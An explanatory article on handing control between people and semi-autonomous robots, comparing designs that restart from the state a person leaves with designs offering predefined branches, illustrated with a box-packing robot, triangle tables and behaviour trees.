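# Handover between humans and semi-autonomous systems: restarting from the state a person leaves, or offering predefined branches

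## What a handover is and the two ways to design the return

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve its goals. By that definition, many systems called "autonomous" are semi-autonomous. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, needs a person when it gets trapped in a tight corner or has to climb stairs to reach another floor. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits until engineers on Earth have assessed the situation and made a new plan.

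A person may step in because they read the situation better than the machine does, as when a police officer waves traffic to a stop. They may also be able to do something the machine cannot, such as carrying the vacuum cleaner upstairs, or do the same thing with more skill, as in Zilberstein's example of removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. The reason matters afterwards because someone who carries, unscrews or repacks things changes the world, while someone who only supplies a judgement leaves it as it was.

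A handover is a transfer of control from a machine to a person, called a takeover, or from a person to a machine, called a handback. The left state is the condition of the world, the task and the machine at the moment of handback. Engineers also use these terms when no person is involved. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a "takeover" happens when a vision-language model (a program that processes images and text together) takes control of a robot from the program that normally moves it, guides the gripper to the right object and then returns control. The normal program still has to continue from the state the model left.

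Handing control back to a robot can be dangerous even when the person has dealt with the difficulty. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, a 1997 paper from NASA's Johnson Space Center, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues explained that the robot has no information about what state the world or the task will be in when the person finishes. The person may forget to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on. More often, they thought, the person would put a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one the robot expects. Either way, the robot starts its next movement from a wrong model of the world.

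### Levels of control

Kortenkamp and colleagues set out five ways of dividing work between a person and a robot. In teleoperation, the person controls every movement and the robot has no autonomy. In guided control, the person steers throughout, but the robot contributes abilities such as grasping or obstacle avoidance. In traded control, the robot performs most tasks alone, but a person occasionally takes complete control, for a difficult subtask or to get the robot out of a dangerous position, and then gives it back. In supervisory control, the robot works almost alone while a person watches constantly and can stop or correct it. In teaming, at the far end of the scale, person and robot both have full autonomy, and the robot receives goals as the other team members do. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter on remotely controlled robots, has a similar scale with fewer steps, from direct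 control through shared control to supervisory control.

Shared control and traded control are easy to confuse. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, quote the distinction that Sheridan and Verplank drew in their work on undersea robots: control is shared when person and computer are active at the same time, and traded when they are active by turns. A formula makes the difference exact. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot that drills, places brackets and drives screws on a mock façade. They compute its command as

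*u* = α·*u*ₕ + β·*u*ᵣ, with α + β = 1,

where *u*ₕ is the person's command and *u*ᵣ the robot's. Setting α to 1 gives teleoperation, setting it to 0 gives full autonomy, and values in between give shared control. In this notation traded control is an α that takes only the values 0 and 1, and jumps from 0 to 1 at the takeover and back again at the handback. Real systems mix the two. On the construction robot the weights blend both commands for much of the work, but when the operator squeezes a grip button, the person's command replaces the blend entirely.

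Trading control suits tasks in which the person has time to come back to the job. Abbink and colleagues argue that in such tasks the person can safely attend to something else in between. Their best-known example is aviation, where pilots act as a backup for the automation, and they list problems that have persisted there for decades, including lost skills and poor awareness of the situation. At both the handover and the handback, whichever of the two takes over has not followed the other's part of the work.

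Few recent robotics papers are labelled traded control. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 papers published in three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024 and classed 12 of them as traded control. The review searched for work on shared control and shared autonomy, so its count probably misses a good deal of research on taking turns.

### A box, three objects and four ways to continue

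A hypothetical robot packs a box in five steps. It opens the box, puts in objects A, B and C in that order, and closes the lid. On one run, it opens the box and places A but fails to grasp B, so a person takes over. The person puts in both B and C, knocks A out onto the table in the process, and hands control back to the robot.

| | Robot's record at the takeover | Left state |
|---|---|---|
| Box | open | open |
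| Object A | in the box | on the table |
| Object B | on the table | in the box |
| Object C | on the table | in the box |

The record is now wrong about all three objects. What should the robot do?

It could start again from step one. It would then reach for a lid that is already open and look for A at its usual pick-up place. Even if it found A, it would next look for B and C where they no longer are. Restarting works only if somebody first empties the box, shuts it and sets everything out again, which undoes the person's work.

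The robot could continue at the interrupted step. The program was handling B, so the gripper goes back to where B used to lie and closes on air. If the robot checks its grasps, it calls the person back for a job that is already done. If it doesn't, it goes through the motions for B and C and then closes the lid on a box without A. The second outcome is worse because the robot neither stops nor sounds an alarm.

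It could read the left state. A camera shows B and C inside, A on the table and the lid open. The goal is all three inside and the lid closed, so two things are missing, and the robot puts A back and closes the lid. It needs no account of what the person did or in which order. It does need to see properly, since a camera that cannot look underneath B may count A as present, and it needs A within reach. (If A broke in the fall and no other A exists, the task is at a dead end, from which even a person's help cannot reach the goal.)

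Or it could stop and show the person a menu with the options "try B again", "go on to C", "close the lid" and "stop". The designer wrote these options before the robot ran, and none of them deals with an A that has fallen out. A person who notices can put A back by hand before choosing "close the lid", but one who doesn't will choose it straight away. If the designer had foreseen the problem, the menu would also include "put A back".

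In the restart design, the machine observes the state the person left and works out from it what to do next, as when it puts A back. In the predefined branching design, the person chooses among continuations that a designer wrote in advance and the machine follows the chosen one, as when it shows the menu. Starting from step one and continuing at the interrupted step are fixed rules that ignore both the state the person left and the person's opinion, though either can be a sensible menu entry. The supervisory software in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) returns the robot to its last known safe state after a fault, and then the operator either has it run the step again or switches to manual control.

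### Why "restart" misleads

The restart design avoids beginning the task again, although that is what "restart" means in everyday speech. The robot that puts A back repeats one of five steps, and only because A fell out.

The technical sense is closest to usage in factory automation. *Sequence Planner* (2019), which presents control software for factory stations where robots and people work together, uses "restart situation" for any moment when the software's estimate of the world no longer matches the world. In its example, the software lists a tightened bolt as an empty hole after the control system reboots. The software may recover by planning again, or by resetting the operation, which means aiming for a state from which the operation could begin instead of for its goal. If both fail, an operator corrects the record or changes the physical world to match it. With the box, that would mean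 either telling the software that A is out and B and C are in, or taking B and C out and putting A back. *Generation of restart states for manufacturing cell controllers* (Andersson, Lennartson and colleagues, 2011) is nearer to the everyday meaning, since in its method the system re-executes parts of its work schedule, though from a computed "restart state" that need not be the beginning.

The word also covers several actions that can succeed or fail separately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes removing an immediate hazard, restoring the conditions needed to reach the goal, and continuing the task. For the box robot, these might be moving the arm clear of the person's hands, putting A back, and closing the lid. The robot could move its arm clear and still ship the box without A.

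### State machines and learned policies

A state machine, one of the two kinds of program that recur in this subject, consists of a list of states the program can be in and a list of transitions between them. Each transition has a starting state, a condition and a next state. The program is in one state at a time and can leave it only by a listed transition. In the box example, the states might be "open the box", "put in A", "put in B", "put in C", "close the lid" and "wait for a person". One transition leads from "put in B" to "wait for a person" if the grasp fails. The menu is the set of transitions that lead out of "wait for a person".

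The state a person leaves is an arrangement of the world. A state in a state machine is a label inside the program, and many arrangements can go with the same label. For example, the program can be in "close the lid" whether A is in the box or on the table.

In surgical robotics, the control program in *Autonomous Vision-Guided Resection of Central Airway Obstruction* (2025) offers the supervisor two predefined branches. It automatically marks regions of the camera image, then prompts the supervisor to accept the result or to reject it and draw the boxes by hand. Because the cutting has only a few phases (reach in, resect, retract), a reader of the program can check every route through it.

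A learned policy is a program that maps what a robot observes (camera images, the positions of its joints, perhaps a written instruction) to its next movements. Developers train it on demonstrations, often recordings of people steering the robot through a task. Because it contains no list of steps and takes in new observations every moment or so, one might expect any learned policy to be a restart design without further effort.

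That expectation can fail in practice. In *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people interfered with robots in the middle of four tasks, one of which was packing two shoes into a shoebox and closing it. They moved objects, took them out of the gripper, or put them back at the start after the robot had finished. An earlier policy, π₀, largely ignored the changes and went on through its fixed phases, much like the box robot that continues at the interrupted step. Its successor, π₀.₅, followed moved objects and retried failed substeps, but when people undid work that was complete or nearly so, it often behaved as if the task were finished. The team's own policy, PRTS, redid only the affected stages and then completed the job. The team credits these recoveries to an extra training objective, which estimates how likely the current situation and action are to lead to the goal. The evidence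 is thin, with about five trials per task and no table of success rates, and the team was testing its own policy against others. Still, the failures of π₀ and π₀.₅ are a useful warning that a policy can receive a camera image of the state a person left and still act on the old one.

State machines and learned policies also work together. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training many robots with a few remote operators, a learned policy produces each robot's movements. The policy runs inside a small state machine that determines who is in control, with states for autonomous running, takeover, human control and resetting the scene.

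### Two ends of a range

"Restart design" and "predefined branching design" are labels for convenience, and a search for either phrase will find little because the practices usually go by other names. *I3L* (2026), a method in which people correct a robot as it works, uses a restart design but has no special term for it. On release, the robot discards its pending plans, holds still until a new one is ready, and "replans from the corrected state". Factories have long used predefined branches. In *On restart of automated manufacturing systems using restart states*, Bergagård and Fabian say that it is common in industry to extend the control system with tailor-made solutions for foreseen errors. They object that this takes a long time and that nobody can guarantee the solutions cover every relevant error.

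Most real systems fall between the two designs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly arranges the ways a robot can recover along a spectrum, from full human involvement, through brief spoken or physical corrections, to recovery by the robot alone. Designs for the return differ in who works out the next step and where the information comes from. The robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which cuts tumours out of kidneys, follows a state machine with fifteen states. Human supervisors oversee the transitions, for instance between making a cutting plan and carrying it out, and can order a new plan instead. Their options are predefined branches, but one of them leads to a newly computed plan.

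In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), a large language model plans for two robots that collect rubbish from rooms. When a grasp fails, an operator takes over by remote control, does the job, and then reports in ordinary words what happened, for example that the towel is now on top of the other robot. The language model rewrites the rest of the plan from that report. The machine works out the next step, as in a restart design, but it relies on the operator's report for the state they left, and that report would leave out anything they had knocked over without noticing.

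Twelve people tried the system, with six pieces of rubbish to collect and a 25-minute limit. The robots collected nothing on their own, an average of 1.6 pieces with help on request, and an average of 2.7 under constant remote control. The comparison cannot show how much the rewritten plan contributed, because the team did not test human help with the plan left unchanged.

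## Listing the states a person can leave behind

Before writing a planner or a menu, designers have to list how the state the robot gets back can differ from the state in which it stopped. This list shows what the robot must be able to observe in a restart design, and which options, such as "put A back", the menu needs in a predefined branching design.

### What can differ at handback

The most obvious state to list is task progress. The person may have done the step the robot failed at, gone on to later steps, skipped something or undone earlier work. In an extreme case, staged in trials by Zhang and colleagues, people moved one of three gears back to where it had started after the robot had finished assembling them. Progress also includes the order of the steps, which is easy to lose track of. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey of robots learning tasks from demonstrations,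 warns that the final appearance of the work can conceal a wrong order of steps. For example, a painted panel may look the same whether or not somebody primed it first.

The person may also leave the surroundings changed, with objects moved, a fastener loose, or new items in the workspace. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #58*, a column for aircraft owners, reports an analysis of 122 maintenance errors at a major airline. More than half were omissions, and in one in ten of those omissions, mechanics had left tools or spare fasteners behind.

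A person can also leave the machine itself in a different state, including its posture, its tool, whatever it is holding, and the mode it is in. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe a simulated two-armed space-station robot that is loading a light. The operator takes over to close the left gripper on the light but commands the right arm by mistake, and that arm grasps a fire extinguisher. The operator then corrects the error, the left arm takes the light, and the robot continues with the extinguisher still in its right gripper. The robot's record includes the extinguisher only because its designers foresaw this kind of mistake and programmed the robot to check its other arms whenever a person does the grasping.

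*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), a test of robots whose instructions change in the middle of a task, also separates progress from physical condition. If the old and new tasks both need an open drawer, the robot doesn't have to open it again. If the robot is holding an object that the new task does not need, it may have to let go before doing anything else.

The last entry is what the person believes the machine will do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who monitor automation, uses the term "automation surprise" for a moment when a system behaves differently than its operator expects. The space-station robot could easily cause one. In its intermediate mode, it asks before each action whether the person or the robot should perform it, but one answer, "robot takes over", also turns off all further questions.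 A person who gives that answer might still expect the robot to ask before its next movement, and a camera could not detect that mistaken belief.

### Thirty-two boxes

Five yes-or-no facts give a rough description of the box task: whether the box is open, whether A, B and C are each inside, and whether the gripper is holding something. Each fact doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2⁵ = 32.

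If the gripper can hold only A, B or C, and an object counts as inside the box only after the gripper has let go of it, the gripper cannot be full while all three objects are in the box. This rules out two of these states, one with the lid open and one with it shut.

The other 30 states fall into three groups. The robot can continue if the normal run passes through the same state, because the next planned step fits. It has to repair first if the task now needs an action that the plan does not contain at that point, such as reopening the lid. It should stop if the five facts are not enough to choose an action.

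| In the box | Lid open, gripper empty | Lid shut, gripper empty | Gripper full, lid open or shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Continue: put in A | Continue: open the box | Stop |
| A | Continue: put in B | Repair: reopen | Stop |
| B | Repair: put in A | Repair: reopen | Stop |
| C | Repair: put in A and B | Repair: reopen | Stop |
| A, B | Continue: put in C | Repair: reopen | Stop |
| A, C | Repair: put in B | Repair: reopen | Stop |
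| B, C | Repair: put in A | Repair: reopen | Stop |
| A, B, C | Continue: close the lid | Continue: nothing left to do | Impossible |

Each entry in the last column stands for two states, so the robot continues from 6 states, repairs first in 10 and stops in 14. Stopping whenever the gripper is full is cautious. In six of those 14 states, two objects are already inside, so the gripper must hold the third. But the robot still cannot detect how the object sits between its fingers after a person has handled it. Adding a sensor for that could let the robot continue or repair first in some of the 14 states.

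The fire extinguisher is a reason to doubt that a state is "impossible". A box robot whose gripper holds the person's screwdriver could well have A, B and C all inside. Marking those two states "stop" as well takes little effort.

Real tasks have far more than five facts. Ten give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The numbers are larger still where order matters. In AVweb's example, eight different nuts come off a bolt in one order but can go back on in 40,320. Nobody can go through such a list line by line, so designers list the facts and write rules for groups of states. Kortenkamp and colleagues had their robot check only what the person's actions were likely to have affected. If somebody had used an arm to grasp, the robot verified the state of all its arms and did not check the rest of its record. This shortens the checking but relies on the designer having guessed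 correctly what a person can disturb.

Almost every list should also include whether anyone is within reach of the machine. For the box, this doubles the number of combinations to 64, and the response to all 32 new ones is "stop". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* describes a death at a factory in Alabama in June 2016. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machinery operator, went into a cell containing several robots to deal with a sensor fault. One of the machines started up while she was inside, and a robotic arm struck and killed her. The company had written procedures for cutting the power before anyone entered, but its supervisors did not enforce them. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers had gone into cells without following the procedures at least five times. A designer who left "person inside the cell" off the list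 because the rules forbid it would have missed a common state in that factory.

### Facts the machine can sense and facts it has to ask for

The robot can sense all five facts about the box most of the time. A camera shows the lid and the contents, and the position of the robot's fingers shows whether they have closed on something. When the lid is shut, the camera can't see the contents, so the robot has to infer them from what is missing on the table. It will then count an object that has rolled under the bench as packed.

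Other facts have to come from the person, such as whether A cracked when it fell, or whether a screw is tight or only finger-tight. One of Kortenkamp and colleagues' requirements is that, at a change of control, the software must let the person correct its record for changes it cannot sense. The robot in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), which copies tasks from videos of people, also relies on its operator. If its gripper has closed completely, the operator can confirm whether the grasp succeeded. The operator can also tell it to skip a step in its plan.

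Asking the person can reveal facts the machine cannot sense, but neither the person nor the machine detects some mistakes. In 1983 two engineers at Eastern Airlines replaced the metal-chip detectors in the oil systems of all three engines of an airliner. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, explains that the new detectors lacked their rubber sealing rings. They had come with tags marking them as serviceable, and in one engineer's experience such parts always had the rings fitted. The engineers then turned each engine on its starter for about ten seconds, the standard check for leaks, and found none. In flight the oil leaked out, all three engines stopped, and the crew landed safely only because they restarted one. If anyone had asked the engineers at the end of the shift whether the job was complete, they would have said yes, because they did not know the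 rings were missing.

### Live states, dead ends and strong systems

The sorting so far has relied on a designer's judgement that the goal is still within reach. Zilberstein calls such a state live, and the system stays in live states until it reaches a dead end. A box closed without A inside is live.

Whether the machine can make this judgement itself depends on whether its planning includes human actions. Zilberstein calls a system type I if it plans without them, so that the system is the only actor in its model of the world. A type I vacuum cleaner cannot work out that it could still clean the upper floor, because its model includes nobody who could carry it there. A type II system plans with human actions and the uncertainty that comes with them. A type II vacuum cleaner might text its owner to ask to be moved upstairs, then wait.

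A type I system cannot guarantee by its own reasoning that it stays in a live state. Its designer may be able to show that it does, using knowledge the system lacks, and the list of states a person can leave behind records that knowledge.

Type II systems can offer a stronger guarantee. Zilberstein assumes that people always act eventually. Given a model of human behaviour that meets this condition, a type II system is strong if it always maintains a safe state and weak otherwise. A realistic model includes late responses and mistakes, so a strong system has to stay safe despite both. Zilberstein suggests overriding actions that lead to dead ends and letting the machine idle in ways that give the person more time.

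The promise is only as reliable as the model of the person. It also covers less than the word "safe" suggests, because Zilberstein treats a safe state as the same thing as a live state, one from which the goal can still be reached. By that definition, a robot about to shut the lid on somebody's fingers is in a safe state unless its designer has made avoiding injury part of the goal.

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turned the definitions into mathematics, with a car as the example. They write each state as a pair ⟨*s*, *a*⟩, where *s* is the situation and *a* is whoever is in control. A function ψ(*s*) gives the set of actors who are able to act in situation *s*, and the live states are

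*L* = {⟨*s*, *a*⟩ : *a* ∈ ψ(*s*)}.

On a road the car can drive, ψ contains both the driver and the car, but on an unmapped road it contains only the driver. A spot on the unmapped road is therefore live only when the driver is in control. Handing control back to the car there creates a dead end, even though nothing has moved. The designer's list therefore needs to record whether each state is live for each party who might be in control.

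In the full version of their paper, Wray and colleagues showed that their model gives the guarantees they wanted and tested it on road data from ten cities. In the model, an attempt to transfer control can always end safely because the car can pull over. A surgical robot halfway through a cut has no equivalent option.

Another approach is to limit what the person may do. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, treat the machine and the person as two players in a game on a graph of states, which the machine wins if the system stays safe forever. If the machine cannot guarantee a win whatever the person does, their method computes the guidelines that restrict the person least while still letting the machine keep the system safe. For the box, one guideline might be "don't put anything where the arm can't reach it".

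### Holding states

All of this assumes that the machine has a holding state, a condition in which it can wait without things getting worse. For the Mars rover Curiosity, which Zilberstein classes as type I, this is safe mode, in which it keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with the control centre. *Curiosity Mars Rover Resumes Full Operations* (2016), a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the rover put itself into safe mode on 2 July 2016 and the team brought it out a week later. The most likely cause was a software mismatch in one way of transferring images. The team planned the rover's work to avoid that method, so the rover went back to work with a new restriction that existed only in its operators' plans.

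A system may also be unable to stay in a holding state indefinitely. Opportunity, an older rover, depended on sunlight, and in June 2018 a dust storm darkened the sky above it. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) describes the low-power mode that engineers believed the rover had entered. In this mode everything is off except a clock, which periodically wakes the computer to check the batteries. If the charge is too low, the computer goes back to sleep. Opportunity had survived a 2007 storm on minimal operations. This time, engineers sent more than a thousand commands over eight months and never heard from the rover again, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019).

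On Earth, the limit is often how quickly other people can respond. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, as saying that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure what to do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

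Waymo acknowledged that the delays had added to the congestion in some cases, and said the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Standing still was therefore a holding state only while few cars did it and people answered quickly. Any "stop and wait" entry on the list needs a note of how long the machine can wait, where, and how many others may be waiting for the same person.

### The finished list

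After listing the states a person can leave behind, individually or in groups, the designer needs to decide which to work on most. This depends mostly on how likely each state is, how easily the machine or the person can detect it, and whether anyone can put things right if the machine continues without accounting for it.

Hardly anyone has published counts of the states people leave behind for robots. The best available guide to which states are likely is aircraft maintenance, where people also reassemble things that others will rely on. Omissions were the most common error in most of the records, including a Boeing database that Hobbs cites and an analysis of more than 1,000 incident reports to NASA. In the airline analysis that AVweb reports, they made up 56% of errors, against 30% for incorrect installation. An Australian study that Hobbs also cites was more mixed, with unsafe operation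 of systems during the work among the most common errors. Hobbs adds that people are especially likely to forget a step when they return to a job after an interruption, and a person whom a robot has called away from other work has at least one interrupted job.

The difficulty of detecting a state matters most when the state is also hard to reverse. *In-Context Learning for Robots* recommends different behaviour depending on the stakes. A small movement can help a robot identify an object's state, but before an irreversible operation the robot may need to inspect the object or ask first. If the robot shuts a lid too early, the lid can be opened again, but a glued lid may not open. A state that is rare, hard to see and impossible to undo can therefore deserve more of the designer's time than one that happens every day and is visible on camera.

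The list for the box robot might look like this. The likelihoods are guesses, to be replaced by counts once the robot has worked with people for a while.

| Left state | Likelihood | Detectability | Reversibility | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C inside, A on the table, lid open | Occasional | Camera | Easy | Repair |
| Lid shut, one object still on the table | Occasional | Camera | Easy until the box ships | Repair |
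| Lid shut, one object under the bench | Rare | Looks finished; the person may not know | Easy until the box ships | Reopen and look |
| Object still in the gripper | Occasional | Finger position, though not which object | Easy with the person's help | Stop |
| Person's screwdriver inside the box | Occasional | Camera, if the software looks for unknown objects | Easy until the box ships | Stop |
| A cracked in the fall | Rare | Usually only the person | None without a spare | Stop |
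| Person expects the robot to wait | Common | Only the person | Depends on the next movement | Announce the movement and ask |
| Someone's hand within reach of the arm | Common | A separate sensor | None if the arm injures them | Stop |

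## Building a restart by reading the state and finding the next step

The table for the box robot pairs each state a person might leave with a response the designer chose in advance. In a restart design, the program must work out the response itself at every handback, even after combinations that nobody listed. It monitors what happens while the person acts, updates its record of the world, finds the step that fits the new state, supplies whatever is missing, and continues.

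In the run where the person packed B and C and knocked A out, no step of the plan fits, because the plan never has B and C inside without A. The repair therefore has to come before the next planned step. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the record accurate and finding the next step.

### Watching the person with the robot's own checks

Kortenkamp and colleagues started from 3T, a three-layer control program for autonomous robots, and changed it so that a person could do some of the work. The bottom layer consists of skills, which are small routines such as grasping, tracking an object or moving around obstacles. The middle layer, a sequencer, holds written procedures that switch skills on and off in the right order. To leave a room, for example, it might use skills for tracking the door, moving, grasping and pulling. The top layer, a planner, turns a goal into a partly ordered list of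 tasks, can divide them among several agents, and replans when something goes wrong.

The sequencer breaks each task on the planner's list into smaller procedures until it reaches skills it can switch on. Along with these skills, it switches on monitors that signal when a particular condition becomes true, such as the left gripper having closed on something. The sequencer ends or replaces an action when a monitor signals, when time runs out, or when the planner changes the plan.

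Because the monitors are separate from the skills that move the robot, the robot can keep monitoring while those skills are off. When a person steers the gripper, the robot runs the same grasp check it would run on its own grasp and marks the step as done if the check succeeds. Sometimes a person does a step in a way the usual sensor can't detect. For example, if a device's electrical switch is disabled and somebody flips the manual one, the robot may get no signal from the device, so it watches the switch through a camera.

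Kortenkamp and colleagues called the underlying difficulty the context registration problem. The robot must keep an accurate and coherent view of the world, the other agents' views of it, and the status of every pending task. Their space-station example, in which the operator grasps a fire extinguisher with the wrong arm, involves all three.

When the operator chooses to do the left-arm grasp by hand, the system starts the monitor for that grasp. The right gripper then closes on the extinguisher, but the left-arm monitor does not report a grasp, so the robot keeps waiting. It continues only after the operator notices the mistake and closes the left gripper on the light.

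That monitor has no information about the right arm, so the record of the extinguisher comes from the separate check of the other arms. The robot uses this record when the operator later orders it to empty its right gripper. It puts the extinguisher in a pouch, where it usually puts held items other than tools.

So the system makes two kinds of check. One checks whether the expected result occurred, using code the robot needs anyway. The other looks for side effects, which someone must anticipate. Kortenkamp and colleagues found that when writing each procedure, they had to specify carefully which steps might leave the record wrong. They hoped that a planner able to devise its own recovery plans would reduce this work and the need for general scans of the surroundings, which take time and computing power.

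A later project, described in Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues' *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, used a robot arm to maintain a mock experiment bay with a battery, bolts and crystals. Only a person could remove and replace the bay's shielding blanket, so control had to pass between person and robot. The team had previously used periodic camera scans to keep the robot's record of the world current. In this project, the robot located an item only when it needed that item and either the stored position was old or an operation on the item had just failed. This greatly reduced scanning, but the record missed changes to anything the robot had no reason to handle, such as a wrench that a person had left in the arm's path.

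Some facts have to come from the person, such as that A is cracked. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the interface to make this easier by showing what the robot has in its record and what it still needs. The success conditions of the steps the person took over can serve as a list of questions. For the box, the robot could display "B in the box: yes" and let the person correct it. A log of what the robot observed during the manual work would help the person spot errors and omissions. The later system had a checklist that showed the predicted and actual values of each affected state side by side.

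The 1997 work was preliminary, consisting of a simulated space station and plans for a flight project to automate some operations of the Space Shuttle's arm. The team had worked only on the sequencer and had not yet applied the planner to traded control. They reported no operator trials or error counts, so the paper is good evidence of what a restart has to handle but not of how often this method succeeds.

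### Triangle tables: the latest step whose conditions hold

If the person does the step the robot is monitoring, the robot goes on to the next one. If the person does anything else, the robot has to search for its place in the plan. A method for this dates from the early 1970s at the Stanford Research Institute, where a wheeled robot pushed boxes from room to room. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a program that carries out plans made by another program, STRIPS. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended it and called its table of tests a triangle table.

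STRIPS describes each action by the facts it needs, the facts it adds and the facts it removes. PLANEX uses these descriptions to work backwards from the goal. For each step it computes a kernel, the set of facts that must be true now if the rest of the plan, from that step onwards, is to reach the goal. For a plan of *n* steps,

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *G*, and *K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ *A*ᵢ),

where *G* is the set of facts the goal requires, *P*ᵢ the facts that step *i* needs before it can run, and *A*ᵢ the facts that step *i* adds. A step's kernel therefore contains what the step itself needs, plus whatever is needed later that the step does not supply. For the box, the formula gives six kernels. (Each also requires an empty gripper.)

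| Kernel | A | B | C | Lid | If it holds, the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (goal) | in box | in box | in box | shut | stops, finished |
| 5 | in box | in box | in box | open | closes the lid |
| 4 | in box | in box | on table | open | puts in C |
| 3 | in box | on table | on table | open | puts in B |
| 2 | on table | on table | on table | open | puts in A |
| 1 | on table | on table | on table | shut | opens the box |

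PLANEX tests the kernels backwards from the goal, carries out the step for the first one that holds, and then searches again from the goal. If the person has put in only B, kernels 6 and 5 fail and kernel 4 holds, so the robot skips B and puts in C. If the person has only knocked A out, kernel 2 holds and the robot puts A in again. The six kernels match the six box states from which the robot could simply continue.

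When the person has packed B and C and knocked out A, no kernel holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. It gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, and reaching any one of them is enough, so STRIPS doesn't have to replan the whole task. Here the single action "put in A" makes kernel 5 true, and PLANEX resumes the old plan at "close the lid".

The triangular layout reduces the number of tests because many facts appear in several kernels. "A is in the box" appears in kernels 3 to 6, so one failed test eliminates all four, and a failed "B is on the table" eliminates the remaining two. In the Stanford experiments, describing a typical state of the rooms took about 160 logical statements, and the program had to search for a proof of each fact it tested. Fikes and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that their order of testing was the most efficient on average.

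Fikes worked through a longer case on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, and its map is wrong in three ways. Box 1 is already beside box 2, an unmapped fifth box stands in the way, and a door marked open is closed. The robot sets off for box 1, bumps into the unknown box, backs away, photographs it and adds it to the map. The search gives the same action, so the robot drives to where it expects box 1 to be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the position. The next search shows that the first two boxes are already together, so the robot skips that push and goes to fetch box 3. At the closed door no kernel holds. STRIPS then finds a five-step detour through a third room, which leads to a state that satisfies the kernel for the last push.

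Fikes was concerned with a robot's own failures and inaccurate maps, so only the robot touches the boxes in this example. The method still suits cases where a person hands control back, because the search uses only the current facts, no matter who changed them.

Fikes and colleagues also made plans more tolerant by replacing particular objects with placeholders. In their imagined scenario, a robot is about to push a box under a window when it finds another box already there. The robot can accept that box and carry on if its plan calls for any box under the window, but not if the plan names box 1. Similarly, if a person replaces a cracked A with a spare, the packing robot should accept the spare, provided its plan requires an object of A's type and not that particular one.

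### Behaviour trees: testing the conditions on every pass

A behaviour tree achieves much of this without a planner running in the background. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) explains the mechanism, which comes from computer games. Many times a second, a signal called a tick travels down from the root of the tree. Each node that receives it returns success, failure or running. A sequence node passes the tick to its children from left to right and stops at the first that returns failure or running. A fallback node does the same but stops at the first that returns success or running. The leaves of the tree test a condition or carry out an action.

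A tree for the box could have a sequence at the root with four children. The first tests whether A is in the box. If it isn't, the child opens the lid if necessary and puts A in. The next two do the same for B and C. The last tests whether the lid is shut and closes it if it isn't.

After the handback with A on the table, the tick reaches the test for A, which fails. The lid is open, so the robot puts A in the box. On later ticks the tests for A, B and C succeed, the test for the lid fails, and the robot closes it. If the person had closed the lid with only A in the box, the test for A would succeed, the test for B would fail, and the robot would reopen the lid. This tree gives a correct next action in all sixteen box states from which the robot can continue or repair. For the other states, the designer can put a test for an empty gripper at the start of the tree and have the robot call a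 person if the test fails.

Designers can derive such trees by the same backward reasoning that produces kernels. They start with a tree that only tests the goal, then replace each condition that may be false with a small tree that tests it and, if necessary, acts to make it true. In an example by Colledanchise and Ögren, an agent has to get inside a house, which requires an open door. The agent can open the door if it is unlocked, or break it down if it is locked but weak and a crowbar is available. Because the repairs are in the tree before the robot starts, the robot doesn't have to compute them at the handback, but it can use only the repairs that the designer, or the program that generated the tree, included.

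*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts behavior trees with state machines, in which each tick starts from the previous state. A tree can move between distant parts of a task without anyone defining a transition between them. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick, the test "ball close" fails and the robot goes back for the ball.

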